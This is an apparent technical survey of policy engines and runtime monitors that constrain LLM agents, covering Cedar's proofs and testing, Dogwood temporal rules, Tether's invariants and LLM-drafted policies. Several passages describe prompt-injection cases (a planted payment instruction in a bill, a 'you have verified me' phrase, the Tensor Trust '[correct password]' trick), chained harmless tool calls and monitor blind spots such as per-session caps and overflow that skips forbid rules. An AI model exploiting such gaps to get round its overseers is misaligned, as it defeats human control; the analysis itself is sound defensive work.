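A governor also cannot enforce rules about what an observer could infer. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that arranges meetings and may reveal when its user is free, but not why the user is busy at other times. Suppose it offers slot 10 when the user's busy period is an ordinary meeting, and slot 11 when that period is a confidential job interview. Both offers are acceptable because both slots are free, but someone who knows the assistant's habits can infer the interview from the offer of slot 11.

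The violation lies in the difference between two runs, and each run is acceptable by itself. An assistant that leaks nothing could have produced either one, so a monitor that sees only one run cannot flag it without risking a false alarm. Pandey and colleagues prove that a monitor of single runs that never raises a false alarm about this rule will catch no violations of it, however intelligent the monitor is. They asked nine language models to judge such runs one action at a time, in 30 trials each. Eight models never blocked anything, and the ninth blocked something in three trials, compared with one in a harmless comparison. When the same models saw both runs together, eight recognised the leak in all 30 trials and the other recognised it in 17.

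An operator can accept false alarms, for example by blocking every message once the assistant has read the reasons, or can compare runs, either live or in a later audit. Pandey and colleagues also mention preventing the leak altogether by generating the offer from the free and busy times alone. The offer then cannot depend on the reasons, because the component that writes it never receives them.

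### Monitors that edit actions

A monitor can enforce more policies if it can do more than stop a program. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), analysed monitors that can also suppress actions and insert them later. Suppose a program that takes any action must eventually write an entry in an audit log. The monitor holds back each action but reports to the program that it succeeded. When the program writes the log entry, the monitor carries out everything it has held. If the program never writes the entry, none of its actions take effect, so the rule is not broken. Databases use the same idea when they group several changes into one transaction.

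The technique works for rules that an acceptable run may break temporarily but always satisfies again later, as when a program completes a series of transactions. It fails for the rule that a program must eventually close every file it opens, if the program can open more than one. A well-behaved program might always have some file open, so the monitor would never reach a point where it could safely release what it held.

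A monitor also cannot fake many of an agent's actions. Ligatti and colleagues note that it cannot, for example, pretend to send an email, wait for the reply and then decide against sending it. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) applies this to agents whose actions are irreversible, using the example of a rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. The governor cannot recall a payment once it has gone out, but if it blocks the payment, it also blocks agents that were about to confirm. Ray proves that a governor which must decide before each irreversible action is again subject to Schneider's limit.

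Some current systems edit actions where they can. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) runs each of an agent's commands in a disposable copy of the file system and holds its network requests at a proxy. The changes take effect only if the policy permits everything the command did. *LEANGUARD* (2026) looks for a permitted version of a forbidden call that keeps the user's intent. Ray shows that substitutions like this do not make more rules enforceable, though they can let agents do more useful work.

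### Checking a step and predicting a program

A question is decidable if some program always answers it correctly in finite time. David and colleagues prove that checking an event is decidable for a contract with a finite list of budgets and simple tests for its other conditions. The monitor looks up the target, the action and the recipients, and adds one cost to each running total, so the time per check doesn't grow with the number of earlier requests.

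No method can inspect programs before they run and certify every agent program that will never break a rule. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, gives the example of a program that searches the even numbers above 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and opens a safe only if it finds one. The program is harmless if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which nobody had settled when he wrote. Watching it run for a million steps without incident doesn't prove that the next step will be safe.

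No checker can always answer correctly whether a given program will ever open the safe. If one could, someone could write a program that runs the checker on its own code, opens the safe if the answer is "never", and stops without opening it if the answer is "at some point". Either answer about this program would be wrong.

A monitor avoids the problem by waiting until the program tries to open the safe and then refusing, so it does not have to predict anything. An inspector who must decide in advance can still reject every program that lacks a proof of safety, but this also rejects some harmless ones. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, Pérez-Acle found that the problem rarely arises by chance. It comes from programs built to cause it, and an attacker steering an agent could have it write one.

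Monitors keep this advantage only if their rules concern the action itself. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites a 2021 result that, for sufficiently powerful systems, no method can always decide during a run whether an action will cause harm. The rule "Send no request outside example.com" is decidable because it doesn't depend on the request's consequences. The people who write the contract have to judge which requests could be harmful.

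### Agent designs that are provably safe under a monitor

Someone has to write a contract for each kind of task. Dongol (2026), in *Relativising Integrity and Robustness*, tries to avoid this by comparing the agent with an ideal version of itself. The real agent makes a plan from the user's task before it reads anything an attacker could have written. The ideal agent follows the same plan under the same monitor, but it reads emails and web pages only as data and never obeys instructions in them. A design is safe against planted instructions if an attacker can achieve through the real agent only what they could also achieve through the ideal one.

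In the main positive result, a monitor removes every tool a planted instruction could call as soon as the agent first reads untrusted text. If nothing later in the session restores those tools, the design is safe for every plan, whatever text the model follows. The result extends a theorem about leaks that appears in a companion paper, *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026). It assumes that each planted instruction leads to a single tool call and that the plan can be trusted, so it relies on the agent more than David and colleagues do.

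Dongol also judged other common defences, each on a small example agent. "Extra" in the table means something that the ideal agent would never leak or do:

| Defence | Prevents extra leaks | Prevents extra actions |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the tools at the first untrusted read | Yes | Yes |
| Remove the tools some steps after that read | No | No |
| The user approves the exact call | Yes | Yes |
| The user approves the next use of a tool | No | No |
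| The tool accepts only listed arguments | Yes | No |
| A separate model without tools reads the untrusted text | No | Yes |
| The same, with labels that keep secrets out of messages | Yes | Yes |
| Mark untrusted text and tell the model not to obey it | No | No |

Whether a proof exists therefore depends on details of timing and wording. For example, if a user approves "send an email", that approval covers whichever email the agent sends first, even if a planted instruction prompted it.

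Some designs prevent extra leaks and extra actions when each is judged separately, but still fail. Dongol describes a support desk where a model decides whether an email contains the customer's credential. An honest customer can get the same reply as an attacker, and an attacker could already test guesses against the ideal desk. But if the model accepts a phrase such as "you have verified me", an attacker can use the same email to pass as any customer. Similarly, in Tensor Trust, an online game where players guard accounts with a secret code and a prompt, the text "[correct password]" opened 43 accounts that used 36 different codes. Comparing the codes in ordinary software removes the weakness.

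The strongest defence also blocks the most legitimate work. In one banking task, a bill contains a planted instruction to pay the attacker as well. Removing the payment tool once the agent has read the bill prevents this, but it also stops the agent from paying the bill. A list of approved payees restricts the agent less and stops payments to strangers, but a planted instruction could still make the agent pay an approved biller twice.

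### Harm through permitted actions

None of these theorems rules out harm that the policy permits, and the policy permits some harm only because nobody wrote a rule against it. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) points to a set of attacks called STAC, which chain individually harmless tool calls and succeed more than 90 percent of the time.

Rules about the whole trace can prevent much of this. Pandey and colleagues gave an agent a calendar task in which each disclosure was acceptable on its own, but together they could exceed what the user had agreed to. The agent, built on the small model Qwen3-30B, exceeded that limit in 22 of 60 runs. A guard that compared each action with the declared purpose still left 20 failures, while one that kept a running total left none and blocked nothing in 120 harmless runs. A running total would also work for Forrester's agent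 that collects 200 customer records one query at a time, and for refunds split into small payments.

In other cases, the action is permitted because the information behind it is false. Dongol considers an agent told to pay the invoice in Bob's latest email. An attacker who can write that invoice can name Mallory as the payee. Even an agent that never obeys planted instructions will pay Mallory, so Dongol's definition does not count this as a failure of the agent. A list of approved payees would catch the payment, as long as the attacker cannot alter the list.

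The remaining harm depends on the meaning of an action. A coding agent with permission to edit a spreadsheet can put a wrong formula in it, and the event looks the same as a correct edit. Sistla and colleagues excluded such attacks when testing their own system because, they argued, no formal rule could stop them without also stopping useful work. This remainder varies with the task but is seldom zero. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) found that ordinary code could enforce 74 percent of the requirements in three benchmarks.

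This adds a term to Littlewood and Rushby's bound. Let h be the probability that an agent does harm on a given request using only permitted actions. Then:

P(harm) ≤ C + pA × pB + h

In the refund example, the first two terms came to 2 in 100,000. If h is 1 in 1,000, it accounts for about 98 percent of the total, and perfecting the governor would hardly change the result. A better agent or a stricter policy would lower h, but the stricter policy would also cause more false blocks.

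Pandey and colleagues conclude from their scheduling example that safety depends on the model, because no monitor of single runs could have certified it. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 for that leak and found none in 80 trials, which is reassuring about that model but is little evidence about its successor.

Despite this objection, the policy still limits the worst case. Suppose a refund agent may pay out at most 2,000 dollars a day. If the governor works, an attacker who completely controls the agent can waste no more than that, and we can be sure of this without knowing anything about the agent. When an agent has a narrow job and a tight budget, the worst permitted outcome is tolerable, and the governor matters more than the agent. But if a general assistant may read all of a company's files and write to anyone, the worst permitted outcome could be ruinous. The governor is still necessary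 there, but most of the remaining risk depends on how well the agent behaves.

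## How is the decision engine checked?

The theorem about web-testing agents holds only if the monitor applies its policy correctly. In a real governor, the decision engine does this job, and it is an ordinary program that can have bugs. Cedar is an open-source policy language from Amazon Web Services (AWS). AWS customers can use it to check their agents' tool calls through a service that left its trial phase in March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). Cedar's developers look for bugs in its engine by combining formal proof with large-scale random testing, and *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) explains the method.

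### Three rules and four requests

A Cedar rule either permits or forbids something. The engine allows a request if at least one permit rule applies to it and no forbid rule does. Suppose a company has three rules for refunds, the last of them borrowed from an example by AWS:

1. Permit a refund of up to 100 dollars.
2. Permit a refund of up to 500 dollars if the customer has platinum status.
3. Forbid a refund if the order is more than 90 days old.

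| Request | Rules that apply | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| $60, standard customer, ordered last week | 1 | Allow |
| $140, standard customer, ordered last week | None | Deny |
| $140, platinum customer, ordered last week | 2 | Allow |
| $60, platinum customer, ordered 120 days ago | 1, 2 and 3 | Deny |

No rule permits or forbids the second request, so Cedar denies it by default. Two rules permit the fourth request, but Cedar denies it because one rule forbids it, and a forbid rule overrides any number of permit rules. Reordering the rules or repeating one would not change these decisions.

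Anyone can check four requests by hand. Cedar's developers wanted to know that the engine behaves this way for every policy and every request.

### A model simple enough to prove things about

They first wrote a second version of the engine in Lean, the proof checker that David and colleagues used for their theorem. Lean is also a programming language, so this model runs and returns verdicts. It leaves out the optimisations and helpful error messages of the real engine. Its central part does three things:

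- It collects the forbid rules that apply to the request.
- It collects the permit rules that apply to the request.
- If the first collection is empty and the second is not, it returns "allow". Otherwise it returns "deny".

The proof that a forbid rule beats a permit rule is short. If a forbid rule applies, the first collection isn't empty, so the condition in the last step is false and the model returns "deny". This argument doesn't depend on what the other rules are or how many there are, so it covers every policy.

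Disselkoen and colleagues proved seven properties. Three are the ones in the refund example: forbid rules override permit rules, requests are denied by default, and the order of the rules doesn't matter. The fourth is that whenever the model allows a request, some permit rule applied to it. The fifth is that the engine can skip irrelevant rules to save time without changing the verdict. The sixth is that every function finishes.

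The seventh is about the validator, which checks a policy before anyone uses it by comparing it with a schema, a list of the kinds of data that requests may contain. If the validator accepts a policy, evaluating that policy on a request that fits the schema never causes a type error, such as comparing a number with a name. This was the hardest proof, and the validator accounts for 4,686 of the 5,714 lines of proof.

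It also matters because Cedar ignores any rule that causes an error. If the engine ignores a permit rule, the worst result is a false block. But if someone misspells "order date" in rule 3 of the refund policy, the engine would skip the rule and allow the refund on the 120-day-old order. All the theorems about verdicts would still be true, since no forbid rule applied. The validator would catch the misspelling, but only if the company runs it.

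### Comparing the model with the real engine

Customers run a production engine written in the programming language Rust. It has 15,693 lines of code, compared with 1,673 for the Lean model. That includes 4,114 lines for the parser, which turns the text of a policy into a data structure and has no counterpart in Lean. Without the parser, the production code is about seven times as long as the model.

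Proofs about the model do not automatically apply to the Rust code. Disselkoen and colleagues considered two ways to have proofs about the product's own code. One was to prove the Rust code correct directly, but the available tools could not handle much of Rust's standard library. The other was to write the whole product in Lean, which translates its programs into C. But few developers know Lean, it lacks many useful libraries, and anyone debugging a failure might have to trace it through machine-generated C.

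They chose differential testing, in which a program generates a random policy, data and a request, and gives them to both versions. If the verdicts differ, at least one version has a bug. The model computes the expected verdict for each test in a median of 6 microseconds, which makes the millions of tests in Zhao and colleagues' calculation practical. However, the random requests may not resemble real ones.

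If the inputs were purely random, most policies would refer to data that doesn't exist, and the tests would mainly exercise the code that handles errors. The generator therefore invents a schema first, then data that fits the schema, then policies and requests that use the data. Even so, 35.5 percent of the conditions in a typical run were just "true" or "false". A newer generator reduced this to 9.7 percent.

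In 2024, the team ran each kind of test for six hours a day. Käldström (2026) reports in *Verifying Cedar Policy’s correctness with property-based and differential response testing* that by April 2026 the tests ran for about twelve hours every night. The project does not release a version that fails these tests, and a new feature stays experimental until it has a Lean model and tests. Torlak (2026) reports in *SymCert* that when Cedar gained dates and durations, the Lean model and proofs took 26 working days, although another new feature took only one day.

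As Knight and Leveson's experiment would predict, the method misses any mistake that the model and the Rust code share. The proofs give some protection because they check the model against separately stated properties. But the seven properties don't cover everything a policy language does, such as how it reads an IP address.

### Where the bugs were

Disselkoen and colleagues listed the bugs they had found and also those that their tests had missed:

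| Component | Found by proving | Found by testing | Missed by testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator and authorizer (decide on requests) | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| Validator | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| Policy parser and printer | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| Formatter (tidies the text of policies) | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Schema parser | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Programming interface | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 4 | 21 | 9 |

The validator had a bug that made it run forever on certain inputs, which the tests had almost no chance of generating. Lean accepts a function only with a proof that it finishes, and trying to write that proof exposed the bug.

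Proofs revealed no bugs in the part that decides on requests. Its logic is simple, and the mistakes were in details. In an unreleased version, the two engines gave different lengths for the same piece of text because one counted bytes and the other counted characters. The team removed the feature because they concluded it would confuse users too. In another case, the model wrongly rejected "::", a valid internet address, which the Rust code handled correctly.

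The most worrying bug was in the Rust evaluator's check for whether something belongs to a group. Testing missed it because the generator never produced an input that triggered it. A rule such as "forbid interns to create lists" depends on that check, and the theorem that forbid beats permit doesn't help if the engine wrongly treats the rule as not applying.

The developers tested the parser but proved nothing about it, for two reasons. Lean had no library for generating parsers, and it was unclear what to prove. A theorem about a parser needs an independent statement of what each text means, and the parser itself is usually the most precise statement available. Their tests printed a policy as text, parsed the text, and compared the result with the original. These tests found six bugs. They could not find the two in the "missed" column, which involved malformed policies, because every test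 began with a well-formed policy.

All these bugs have been fixed, but the theorems still don't cover the parser. They apply to the rule the parser produces, so if that differs from the rule someone wrote, the engine will apply the wrong rule.

### Security flaws in 2026

Several security advisories about Cedar appeared in 2026, and they concern software around the engine.

The clearest case is an add-on for Express, a framework for building websites. The add-on translates each web request into an authorization request for Cedar. OSV's *CVE-2026-49473* (2026), an entry in a public database of vulnerabilities, gives the example of a site where only administrators may list all users (at /users), while anyone who has logged in may view a single user (at /users/ followed by an ID). An attacker requests /users/?x=1. The add-on mistakes "?x=1" for a user's ID and sends Cedar a request to view a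 single user, which Cedar correctly approves. Express ignores "?x=1" and returns the full list. The database rates the flaw 8.8 out of 10 for severity.

Three more flaws were in CedarJava, which lets programs written in Java use the engine:

- Java programs send data to the Rust engine in a text format that reserves certain names for special purposes. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-55772* (2026), an attacker who could choose the names in a record, for instance through the headers of a web request, could make the engine mistake the record for a reference to a user or group.
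- GitLab's *CVE-2026-55773* (2026) lists a flaw that let attackers insert text of their own into a policy. It affects only programs that build policies from users' input while running, as Miggo's *CVE-2026-55773* explains.
- GitLab's *CVE-2026-55771* (2026) describes comparisons that could wrongly treat values as equal or unequal.

None of these four flaws was in code that the Lean model covers. That is encouraging about the method, but it is weak evidence that the engine has no flaws left, since nobody knows how hard attackers and researchers looked at each part. It is also less reassuring for people who rely on a governor, because a channel that included the Express add-on was imperfect all along, in Littlewood and Rushby's sense, whatever Lean had proved about the engine. An agent's governor needs a translator like that add-on to turn the text of a tool call into a request the engine can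 evaluate.

### An engine that remembers

Cedar evaluates each request separately, so it can catch a refund split into small payments only if other software keeps a running total and passes it to Cedar with each request. The theorems about Cedar don't cover that software.

Tether, which runs an agent's commands in a disposable copy of the file system, has an engine that keeps records itself. In an example from Sistla and colleagues, an agent uploads a harmless status report, copies a confidential list of servers over it, and uploads the file again. Tether allows the first upload but denies the second, even though the commands are identical, because the copying step changed the file's label from "public" to "sensitive".

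The engine stores a label for each file and network address, another for whatever the agent has read so far, and the agent's level of privilege. Each of the eleven kinds of action, such as reading, copying and uploading, changes these records in a fixed way.

Tether's policy language is defined in Lean, and the same definition is the program that runs. There is no separate production engine, so nobody has to test whether it matches the model. Sistla and colleagues proved four properties:

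- If a rule denies an action, adding more permissive rules cannot reverse the denial.
- A policy can require a second policy. If the second policy denies an action, nothing in the first can allow it.
- The order of the rules does not matter.
- A denied action leaves the engine's records unchanged.

The first three properties resemble Cedar's. The fourth matters only for an engine that stores state between decisions. When an agent deletes a file, Tether resets the file's label to the least restrictive one. If a *denied* deletion also reset the label, an agent could try to delete the list of servers, be refused, and then upload the list as a public file.

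Denial by default is not one of the four. Whoever writes a Tether policy chooses the default, and the policy Sistla and colleagues used in their experiments allows any action that no rule covers.

Using one definition for both purposes has the drawbacks that deterred Cedar's developers. Whoever maintains the engine has to know Lean, and the guarantee depends on Lean's compiler as well as its proof checker. The effect on speed is less clear. Sistla and colleagues give no timings for the engine, and they attribute the slowness of their experiments to the tool that traces what each command does. They suggest that a busier system could use a Rust version and compare it with the Lean definition by differential testing, as Cedar does, but the running code would then be separate from the definition that the proofs cover. Lean need not be slow, though. In Cedar's tests, the Lean model took a median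 of 6 microseconds and the production engine took 10, although the production engine also does more.

Other engines store past events instead of labels. Sistla and colleagues describe Dogwood, a 2026 extension of Cedar that can consider past tool calls, by default those from the last 24 hours. Such rules belong to temporal logic, which adds terms such as "previously" and "within seven days" to ordinary logic. An example is "every refund above 100 dollars must follow a manager's approval of the same order within the past seven days". An engine for these rules must determine which past events it can safely discard, and a mistake may cause no harm until days later.

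Researchers had verified a monitor for temporal logic well before Dogwood. In *A Formally Verified Monitor for Metric First-Order Temporal Logic* (2019), David Basin, Dmitriy Traytel and colleagues proved their algorithm correct in Isabelle, a proof assistant similar to Lean, and extracted a working program from the proof. Much as Cedar's developers do with their model, they then compared the program with two existing, unverified monitors, and found discrepancies in the outputs. Their monitor reports violations instead of preventing them, and for a rule about the future it may have to wait before giving a verdict. A governor could therefore use it most easily for rules about the past, like the one about a manager's approval.

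### Engines checked only by tests

The developers who build Microsoft's open-source governor, the Agent Governance Toolkit, rely on testing. The toolkit accepts policies written in Cedar, in a simple format for lists of rules, or in Rego, the language of the popular engine Open Policy Agent. *Microsoft Agent Governance Toolkit*, an online guide to the software, reports more than 13,000 tests. Of these, 992 check the toolkit against its written specifications, including 68 that concern the policy engine. Seven programs also feed the toolkit random inputs.

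These numbers are hard to compare with those for Cedar, which has more than 20,000 lines of ordinary tests in addition to the random ones. The main difference is where the correct answer for each test comes from. In an ordinary test, someone writes down an input and the correct verdict, so the test covers only cases that someone thought of. Random inputs cover more cases, but without a model or a stated property to check the results against, they reveal only crashes, not wrong verdicts. The guide also reports that no policy violations got through in benchmarks, but this is evidence only about the violations those benchmarks included.

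For a simple policy, such as one that only lists which tools an agent may call, this may be enough, because a few dozen tests can cover nearly everything the engine has to do. A model becomes more worthwhile as the policy language gains groups, dates and nested conditions, since Cedar's tests found disagreements in those features.

A language designed for proof can also be fast. Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024) found in *Cedar* that Cedar decided requests 43 to 81 times faster than Rego in three example applications. They developed Cedar, so they had an interest in the result, but a plausible reason for it is that Cedar has no general loops, which makes policies quicker to evaluate and easier to reason about.

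The tested engine handles errors more safely than the proved one. According to the guide, Microsoft's toolkit denies a request if evaluating it causes any error, whereas Cedar ignores the rule that caused the error. Cedar's validator prevents type errors, but Torlak's list of possible errors also includes arithmetic overflow, which happens when a result is too large for the engine to represent. Suppose one rule permits an agent to export customer records, and another forbids it if the number requested plus the number already exported is above 1,000. Programmers often request the largest possible number when they mean "no limit". If an agent does this after an earlier export, the sum overflows, Cedar skips the forbid rule, and the agent can export everything. The company can avoid this by putting the limit in the permit rule instead. Cedar would then skip the permit rule when the sum overflowed,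 and deny the request because no other rule permits it.

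## Does the policy say what its authors meant?

A policy engine without bugs will still enforce a mistaken policy exactly as written. AWS gave a small example in August 2026, when it released Dogwood, the extension of Cedar whose rules can take past tool calls into account. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* retells the example, in which an agent that may transfer no more than 5,000 dollars in total asks for three transfers of 2,000 dollars at the same moment.

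Dogwood records a "request" event when the agent asks for an action and a "response" event when the tool reports success. Whoever writes the cap has to choose which events to add up. Responses seem the natural choice, since no money moves until a transfer completes.

| Transfer | Completed so far, plus this one | Verdict | Requested so far, including this one | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2,000 | Allow | $2,000 | Allow |
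| 2 | $2,000 | Allow | $4,000 | Allow |
| 3 | $2,000 | Allow | $6,000 | Deny |

The engine decides on all the transfers before any of them has completed, so a cap that counts responses lets 6,000 dollars out. In Dogwood, the two versions in the table differ by one word. They give the same verdicts when transfers come one at a time, so an author who tests the rule by hand may never notice the difference.

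Requests are the wrong choice for other rules. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* describes a cool-down, which forbids a transfer if another one happened within the last minute. A request counts as part of its own history, so if the rule used requests, every transfer would match itself and be blocked. The rule therefore uses responses, so two transfers sent together would both pass. AWS's rule for one-time approvals has the same gap, because an approval counts as unused until a transfer completes. AWS advises developers to let each action finish before they start one that depends on it, but a governor should not depend on developers following that advice.

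AWS's documentation is also unclear about whether a denied attempt counts toward the cap. *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* counts denied attempts as requests, but the reference page with the cool-down example describes a request event as the record of an *authorized* request and lists denials as errors. If denied attempts do count, an agent that asks for 50,000 dollars by mistake and is denied will have every further transfer blocked until that request is too old to count.

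### Searching for a disagreement

Cedar's developers have tools that can find some mistakes of this kind without anyone having to think of an example that exposes them. The tools do not work on Dogwood's conditions about past events, so a company that wants to cap a running total has to do without this analysis. InfoQ reports that AWS acknowledges this limitation and gives it as the reason for making Dogwood a separate language.

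The analysis starts by turning policies into logic. Take the refund policy from the previous section, with its limits of 100 dollars for standard customers, 500 dollars for platinum customers and 90 days for the age of the order. Let a be the amount, p the statement that the customer has platinum status, and d the age of the order in days. The policy allows a refund exactly when this formula is true:

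Old: (a ≤ 100 or (a ≤ 500 and p)) and d ≤ 90

Suppose a colleague merges the three rules into one, and the result is:

New: (a ≤ 100 or p) and d ≤ 90

Both policies give the same verdicts on all four requests in the earlier table, so those tests would not reveal any problem.

A solver is a program that searches for values that make a formula true. To compare the policies, it looks for a request that the new one allows and the old one denies, which is the formula "New and not Old". The search is short enough to do by hand:

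- The new policy allows the request, so d is at most 90.
- The old policy must therefore deny it because of the amount, so a is above 100.
- With a above 100, the new policy allows the request only if p is true.
- The old policy would allow a platinum customer up to 500 dollars, so a must be above 500.

The solver might return a platinum customer who wants 9,000 dollars for an order from yesterday. The colleague dropped the 500-dollar limit.

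The solver then searches for a request that the old policy allows and the new one denies. It finds none, which proves that the new policy causes no new false blocks. Once the colleague restores the limit, neither search finds anything, so the two policies agree on every possible request, including those nobody thought to test. A person still has to decide which policy was right when they differed.

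The same method can check a single policy against a plain statement, such as "no refund exceeds 500 dollars". Solvers do this routinely in cloud security. Amazon says one of them, cvc5, runs about a billion checks a day across AWS.

Rules about the past are harder to analyze because a history can have any length. A refund request has a fixed list of fields, so one formula covers every request. Dogwood first answers a question about the past, then passes the answer to Cedar as one more field. An analysis of the Cedar part alone would have to assume that this field could be true or false at any time, so it could not show that the total stays below 5,000 dollars.

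### Seven invariants for twenty-four rules

Some rules with memory do allow proofs, though. For Tether, which stores labels instead of past events, Sistla and colleagues proved seven invariants about the policy they used in their tests. The policy has 24 rules: seven about secrets and untrusted data, six about system files, ten about the network and one about administrator privileges. It also has long lists of paths and exceptions, so few people could read it all and be sure it has no gap.

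Each invariant holds after any sequence of allowed actions, however long:

| Invariant | What stays true |
|---|---|
| No secret access | Secret data never reaches the agent |
| No tainted escalation | An agent that has seen sensitive, secret or untrusted data cannot gain higher privileges |
| System integrity | Protected system files stay unchanged, apart from listed exceptions |
| No tainted protected edits | An agent that has seen sensitive, secret or untrusted data cannot change protected files other than caches |
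| No exfiltration | Secret data stays on local hosts, and sensitive data reaches only those and the application's own services |
| Host blocklist | The agent sends nothing to a blocked host |
| Host allowlist | The agent exchanges data only with local hosts, the application's services and declared hosts |

The proof of the first one shows how the method works. Tether has four confidentiality levels: public, internal, sensitive and secret. The agent's label is the highest level of anything it has read. Part of the invariant is that if the agent's label starts at "sensitive" or lower, it never rises to "secret".

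Only two of Tether's eleven kinds of action can change the agent's label: reading a file and receiving data from the network. The rules allow either one only if the source's label is "sensitive" or lower. The agent's new label is the higher of its old label and the source's, so if the old label was "sensitive" or lower, the new one is too. The other nine kinds of action leave the label alone, as does any action the engine denies. An agent that starts at "sensitive" or lower therefore stays there through any sequence of actions.

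This would be little use if an agent could strip a file's label by copying the file. The invariant therefore has a second part, which covers the data rather than the labels. It requires that nothing from a file labelled "secret" at the start ever reaches the agent. To prove this, Sistla and colleagues also had to show that an action cannot move secret data without its label, so that a copy of a secret file, for example, is also labelled secret.

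Suppose the author had thought only of files and left out the rule about receiving data from the network. The proof would fail at that action because nothing would limit the source's label. The author could see which rule to add from a one-step counterexample, in which the agent receives data from a host labelled "secret".

Sistla and colleagues have a language model look for either a proof or a counterexample, and Lean checks whatever it produces and rejects any wrong proof. But the model may run out of its search budget without finding either, and then the policy's author doesn't know whether the policy is safe.

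### Mistakes in the invariants

People also write the invariants, and may get them wrong. Sistla and colleagues reply that checking a policy can be simpler than writing one. A query for the invariant about secrets takes about three lines, and a manager who could not follow 24 rules can judge whether "secret data never reaches the agent" is what the company wants. In addition, a mistake in one of the rules goes unnoticed only if the invariants happen to allow it.

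I find this reply convincing for mistakes in the rules, but less convincing for mistakes in the labels, which both the rules and the invariants depend on.

The policy Sistla and colleagues published, with its lists shortened for print, labels the Linux file that holds users' hashed passwords "internal". The rules let internal data go to any declared host, and the default list of declared hosts covers every host. Unless the settings for a task change one of these, an agent that can read the file could upload it to a stranger's server without violating any of the seven invariants. The label may be deliberate, since routine administration involves that file, but a proof cannot establish whether the label is right.

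The two invariants about hosts also restrict nothing by default, because the lists declare every host and block none. They start to restrict hosts when someone fills in the lists for a task. Like the theorem about contracts, the seven invariants don't protect against false blocks.

If one person misjudges how confidential a file is, the mistake ends up in both the rules and the invariants. Littlewood and Rushby's C represents this kind of shared flaw. Having a second person label the files independently would reduce the risk more than another proof would.

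### Policies drafted by language models

Sistla and colleagues had a language model draft Tether's rules from a description of the environment and some safety goals. They ran each draft on recorded agent sessions from their benchmarks, checked the invariants in Lean, and repeated the process until the invariants held and the policy no longer blocked too much harmless work. For comparison, they mention that practical policies for SELinux, a security system for Linux, took about five years.

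The final policy stopped all 344 attacks whose actions Tether could trace, and blocked 74 of 1,590 harmless sessions, or 4.7 percent. That false-block rate is probably lower than it would be on other sessions, because the loop used sessions from the same benchmarks. The rate also depends on what counts as an error. In 50 of the 74 sessions, the agent had edited a protected file that its task didn't mention, sometimes while installing a package. Sistla and colleagues consider those denials correct, but a company that wanted the package installed might count them as errors.

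AWS's drafting service starts from a document that a company already has, such as a bank's rules for its staff. According to AWS, it works in four steps:

1. It splits the document into single rules.
2. It sets aside the rules that Dogwood cannot express.
3. A model translates the remaining rules.
4. A compiler checks that each translation is well formed and uses only names that exist in the agent's tools. If not, the model gets the error messages and tries again, up to a fixed number of times.

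It sets aside rules such as "act in the customer's best financial interest", which doesn't concern any particular action, and a ban on weekend wire transfers, because Dogwood can't check the day of the week. Without the second step, the model might turn such a rule into one that compiles but enforces something else.

AWS warns that the compiler cannot confirm that a rule matches what its author meant, and one of its own examples shows such a mismatch. A bank wants to block any transfer that would bring the total for the past 12 hours above 50,000 dollars. The generated rule adds up the right amounts, but AWS's *Temporal policies* explains that the engine keeps a separate history for each session and that the caller chooses the session's ID. Each new session restarts the count, so the real limit is 50,000 dollars per session. The service would set aside a rule that explicitly covered all of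 a customer's sessions, but it accepts a sentence that doesn't mention sessions and turns it into a rule that counts each session separately.

Units can cause a similar mistake. The bank's 2,500-dollar refund limit becomes the number 2500, and if the refund tool counts in cents, the rule blocks refunds above 25 dollars.

Even a faithful translation can stop working when someone adds another rule. The bank allows refunds "only during business hours", and the model turns this into a rule that permits refunds during those hours. But a request needs to match only one permit rule, so if the bank later adds one for platinum customers, those customers can get refunds at midnight. A rule that forbids refunds outside business hours would prevent this. A solver could also find the problem by comparing the policy before and after the change, since neither rule concerns past events.

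The available accuracy figures do not measure how often a drafted rule matches its author's intention. AWS advertises "up to 99%" accuracy for Automated Reasoning checks, a related product that translates a chatbot's answers into logic and tests them against a policy. AWS's *Automated Reasoning policy refinement in Amazon Bedrock* limits that figure to unambiguous translations, but much of the difficulty with policies comes from ambiguous sentences. AWS's guide to drafting Dogwood rules gives no figure. For plain Cedar rules, a better measure would be easy to build. Experts could write the correct rule for several hundred sentences, and a solver could check whether the model's version ever gives a different result.

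Until then, the main safeguard is a person who compares each generated rule with the sentence it came from, which is harder than it sounds. Marc Brooker, one of Dogwood's creators, acknowledges in Help Net Security's *Strands Box* (2026) that Dogwood policies can look hard to read and write, but says the best coding agents already write them well.

AWS released a preview of Greenlight in December 2026. According to Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026), a model drafts rules from a company's procedures, security standards and logs of past tool calls, and automated reasoning flags rules that conflict. Logs are a questionable source for rules because they record what agents did, which may not be what the company wanted.

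Logic can rule out a misreading of the formal rule, but the model may already have mistranslated the company's sentence when it wrote that rule. AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, therefore claimed too much when he said that the mathematics leaves "no chance of misinterpretation", as quoted in ITWeb's *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents*. Computertrends' *AWS Greenlight staví matematické zábrany kolem agentů s umělou inteligencí*, a Czech report on the launch, quotes a narrower claim from AWS's Bice, who said that a proof covers only the policies and the system that the customer has specified and modelled.

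### Testing the tests

Companies can also test a policy with example requests and the verdicts they expect. This works for rules about past events, where a solver is no help, but the tests may miss cases that the policy's author also missed. Testers can look for such gaps with mutation testing, in which they deliberately alter a rule and rerun the tests to see whether any fail.

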